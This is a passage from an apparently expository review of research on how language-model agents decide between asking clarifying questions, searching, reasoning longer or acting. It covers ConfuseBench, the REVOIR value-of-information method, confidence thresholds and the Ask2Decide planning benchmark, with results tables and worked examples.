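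*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can choose the right remedy for their uncertainty. Its benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases. In some, the model lacks a necessary document and should search. In others, the question is clear but too hard for the model, which should reason for longer. In the rest, the question is ambiguous and the model should ask for clarification.

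The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, correctly identified the source of its uncertainty in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 49%. The models attributed their uncertainty to an ambiguous question far too often. GPT-4o correctly identified 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents and 20% of those beyond its ability. For Llama-3-70B, the corresponding figures were 97%, 12% and 2%. Llama's overall accuracy was 41%, barely above the 38% or so that it would get by labeling every question ambiguous. Ren and colleagues found a similar bias in newer models.

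Irrelevant documents can lead a model to ask needless questions. If a user clearly asks for a yoga class in New York and the model is also given a stray document about classes in London, it might ask whether the user means London. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model write its follow-up question first, then check what kind of answer it would have. If the answer is a single objective fact, the system should search for it. If several answers would fit, it should ask the user. If the follow-up only rephrases the original question, the model has probably not understood that question and should reason for longer.

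### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that scores questions by their effect on the task instead of by entropy. Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 argument wrote the paper with a new co-author.

A user who asks "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. In REVOIR's question-answering setup, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, each divided by their total, serve as an approximate posterior over the hypotheses.

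The model then writes five candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each hypothesized intent would give. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, drafts a reply and scores that reply against the hypotheses. The average score is the estimated benefit of acting after the answer. REVOIR asks its best question only if

expected score after the answer − cost of asking > expected score of replying now

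Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user means the 1947 film, a 30% chance that they mean the remake and a 10% chance that they mean the television version. A reply that covers only the 1947 film has an expected score of 0.6. If a question would settle which version the user means and raise the score to 1, it is worth asking as long as its drawbacks amount to less than 0.4 on the same scale. A reply that lists the actor for every version might score 0.9 whichever one the user means, and a question could then add at most 0.1.

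When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it often gave such catch-all replies, listing several interpretations, and scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalize long answers, so the scores probably overstate the quality of these replies. The approach also works only when one action suits every interpretation. A booking agent, for example, can't reserve a seat on both Fridays' flights without paying for both.

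Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that REVOIR reduces to information gain when asking carries no penalty, acting brings no information, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the user's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure of a question's value for someone whose only goal is to state accurate probabilities, as scored by a logarithmic rule.

### When the user can correct a mistake

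Users can often correct a wrong reply, so acting can also bring information. REVOIR adds this to the value of replying at once:

value of replying now = expected score of the reply + chance of a correction × (expected score after the correction − cost of the correction)

It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight given to any hypothesis, so if the largest weight is 60%, the estimated chance is 40%.

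Suppose a clarifying question has a loss of 1, a correction has a loss of 2, and the first reply has a 70% chance of being right. Replying at once has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the system should not ask. But some corrections come too late to help, as one would for the prescriber after an allergic reaction. If users overlook half of the wrong replies, and each overlooked error has a loss of 10, the expected loss of replying at once rises to 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8, so the system should ask.

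Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, with a language model simulating the user. They compared it with *ReAct*, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and with a version of REVOIR that maximizes information gain. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 380 test cases. Both versions of REVOIR could use the same number of words before a penalty applied.

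| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Answer score (0 to 1) | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when the user could correct mistakes. Its total interruptions, counting both questions and corrections, fell from 5.2 to 3.6, while those of ReAct and the information-gain version rose. With the smallest word allowance, REVOIR still halved its questions, but the corrections raised its total slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

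The differences in answer quality were small. A model that saw the correct answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.62, so there was little room for improvement over answering directly. REVOIR improved on ReAct in this test mainly by interrupting the user less often when corrections were possible.

More reasoning did not replace the calculation. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer instead of considering whether more information would help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in reasoning also made models abstain less.

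A second test, ADAPT, simulates a household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose preferences were among the examples in its prompt. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

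The examples account for part of that lead. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50–52% of preferences, about the same as a policy that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The rule for asking therefore seems to have eliminated most questions with little loss in quality, while the examples raised the share of preferences satisfied by about 7 points.

### Alternatives based on thresholds

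A simpler approach is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) compares this with a calculation much like REVOIR's but without corrections. The paper's system asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so it can list every possible answer. For each answer, a language model estimates how likely the user is to give it and how the probabilities would then change.

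The method was tested on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping with details missing from the request. In one game, the agent earned a reward of 1 for identifying the right animal out of 100, and in another it earned 10 for choosing the right diagnosis out of 15. Without any tuning, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. For flight recommendations with GPT-4.1, it averaged 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as a policy that always asked four.

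One pair of games shows how a fixed confidence threshold can stop the questions too early or too late. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05, and the confidence method stopped asking once it reached 90% confidence. In the medical game, it stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-based method asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, both methods correctly answered alpaca, but the value-based method needed eight questions and the confidence method used seventeen.

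The next table shows the combined score for the two games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the cost of questions.

| Cost per question | Value-based method | Best tuned alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | always asked 5 questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | asked until 50% confident |
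| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | never asked |

When asking carried a penalty of 0.20, the method did worse than never asking. An agent with accurate estimates would ask only when it expected to gain, so having the option to ask should not hurt it on average. The model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses, which may partly explain the overestimate.

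Confidence scores also don't distinguish a hard task from a vague request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates the two by prompting the agent to report, at each step, both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the agent would have to guess a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or higher.

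Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. On household tasks, the F1 score for asking at the right times averaged 0.68, compared with 0.39 for agents that gave a single confidence score and 0.50 for those that could also see their earlier scores. On shopping tasks, the corresponding averages were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21.

These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that asks about every request. Such an agent would catch all the vague requests and be justified in asking half the time, for an F1 score of 0.67. On household tasks, the separate score had about the same F1, but using it avoided many needless questions. Decisions based on it were right 68% of the time on average, against 50% for always asking. On shopping tasks, they were right only 49% of the time.

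Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of vague household requests that GPT-5.1 caught from 48% to 4%, but improved DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88. Average task success was slightly lower with the separate score (27.0%) than with the simplest prompt (28.6%). Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra demands on the model's reasoning.

A separate score for how vague a request is helps a controller choose between asking and searching, but it doesn't measure whether the missing detail matters. A request for "a shirt" leaves the colour open whether or not the buyer cares about it, and a fixed threshold treats a cheap, returnable shirt the same as an expensive, non-returnable one. The score would be more useful as an input to a calculation of the net value of asking than as a replacement for it.

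### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects. The agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?", but if it asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", it might learn that the deadline is 10:00 instead of 11:40.

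An optimization program, or solver, calculates what each missing fact is worth. A plan has a loss of 1 if it can't be carried out. For a workable plan, the loss is the relative gap from the best plan, so a plan that costs 20% more has a loss of 0.20. The maximum is 1. The value of a fact is then

value of a fact = lowest achievable worst-case loss for a planner who doesn't know whether the fact holds

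Suppose a fact only rules out some plans, and the best remaining plan costs 10% more. A cautious planner could choose that plan without asking and lose at most 0.10, so the fact is worth 0.10. A planner who never considered that some plans might be ruled out might choose a forbidden one and lose 1. Unlike net value, this measure does not average over probabilities or account for the burden of asking.

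A fact can greatly affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the highest possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the records' price for glucose syrup were right, but the best blend is the same at either price, so learning the true price is worth nothing once the other facts are known. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and learning it is worth 0.093.

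Many of the useful facts have look-alikes that leave the best plan unchanged. In one task, a new return time for vehicle 1 changes the best plan, but a similar one for vehicle 2 doesn't. An agent that understood which facts mattered would uncover the useful facts much more often than the look-alikes. The table shows what four models uncovered before submitting their first plans, and how those plans compared with plans made with every fact supplied.

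| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered | First plans infeasible | Average loss | Average loss with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

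When the agents had to ask for missing facts, 58–98% of their first plans were infeasible, compared with 5–28% when they were given every fact. This is strong evidence that better reasoning alone will not remove the need for clarification. GPT-6.1 Sol solved the fully described problems almost perfectly, but failed on most tasks when it had to find out what the problem was.

Asking more questions didn't solve this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but uncovered 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank possible questions by how much their answers could change the plan. An agent could rank only questions about facts it had thought of, but the ranking would still separate many useful facts from their look-alikes.

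Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which repaired many failures. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss fell from 0.60 to 0.42, and that of GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, fell from 0.98 to 0.62. Trial and error can therefore replace some questions when a failed attempt does no harm, but it would be a poor policy for a delivery company that discovers the mistake after its vans have left.

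### What can go wrong in the calculation

Both value-based methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss facts that matter only in combination, as with the pair of code reviews that was worth buying when a single review wasn't. In Ask2Decide, learning that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes is worth nothing to an agent that knows only the records, because it doesn't change the best plan. Once the agent knows the other missing facts, learning this rule is worth 0.141. Conversely, the return time for vehicle 1 is worth 0.353 on its own but only 0.007 once the agent knows the rest. An agent that ranked its questions once at the start would therefore ask some of the wrong ones. Recalculating after every answer helps, but a one-step method can still stop too early if no single question seems worthwhile.

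The penalty for asking a question is usually a guess. REVOIR uses word limits, and Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, although a user may find the tenth question far more annoying than the first. A rough guess is enough in the allergy example, where a question is worth 0.9 for a patient at 1% risk and 6 for a patient at 40%, before subtracting the penalty. At any penalty between 0.9 and 6, the best policy is to ask only the high-risk patients. A pipeline builder can likewise check whether the best policy changes within a plausible range of penalties, and needs a better estimate only if it does.

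Errors in the model of the user can do more damage. If the user's real intent is not among REVOIR's five hypotheses, the calculation may show no benefit from asking. It can also overestimate a question's value by assuming that every answer is correct. Suppose one in ten allergic patients wrongly answers "no" when the prescriber asks. Among the 100 high-risk patients, 36 would report their allergy and get the substitute, while 4 would deny it and get the drug. Including the loss from asking itself, the loss is 9.6 per patient instead of 6, and the net value of the question falls from 4 to 0.4.

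Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR when its model of the user didn't match the user's behavior. They made the simulated user give unhelpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20% of the time, but didn't change REVOIR's model. REVOIR still had the highest answer scores with both Llama models when the user couldn't correct mistakes. They have not yet tested it in live conversations with people.

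A small study in which people reviewed recorded conversations suggests that real users would correct fewer mistakes than the simulated user does. Of 18 final answers that the simulated user rejected, people would have been satisfied with 10, including six that conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. If that is typical, REVOIR relies too much on later corrections and should ask more often.

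People who do notice a mistake may not explain it. In Ask2Decide, 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions, with access to the missing facts and a check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model in the same role left the fact out only 7% of the time. Tests that use such a model to simulate users therefore overstate how informative people's corrections are.

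The planning agent usually recovered in the human sessions, which covered 22 mostly smaller tasks. Infeasible plans fell from 33% at the first attempt to 8% at the last. But an agent that treats every rejection as a full correction may revise the wrong part of its plan. After a bare "that won't work", the agent has good reason to doubt the plan but doesn't know what to change, so asking a specific question about a vehicle, a person or a time is often more useful than guessing again.
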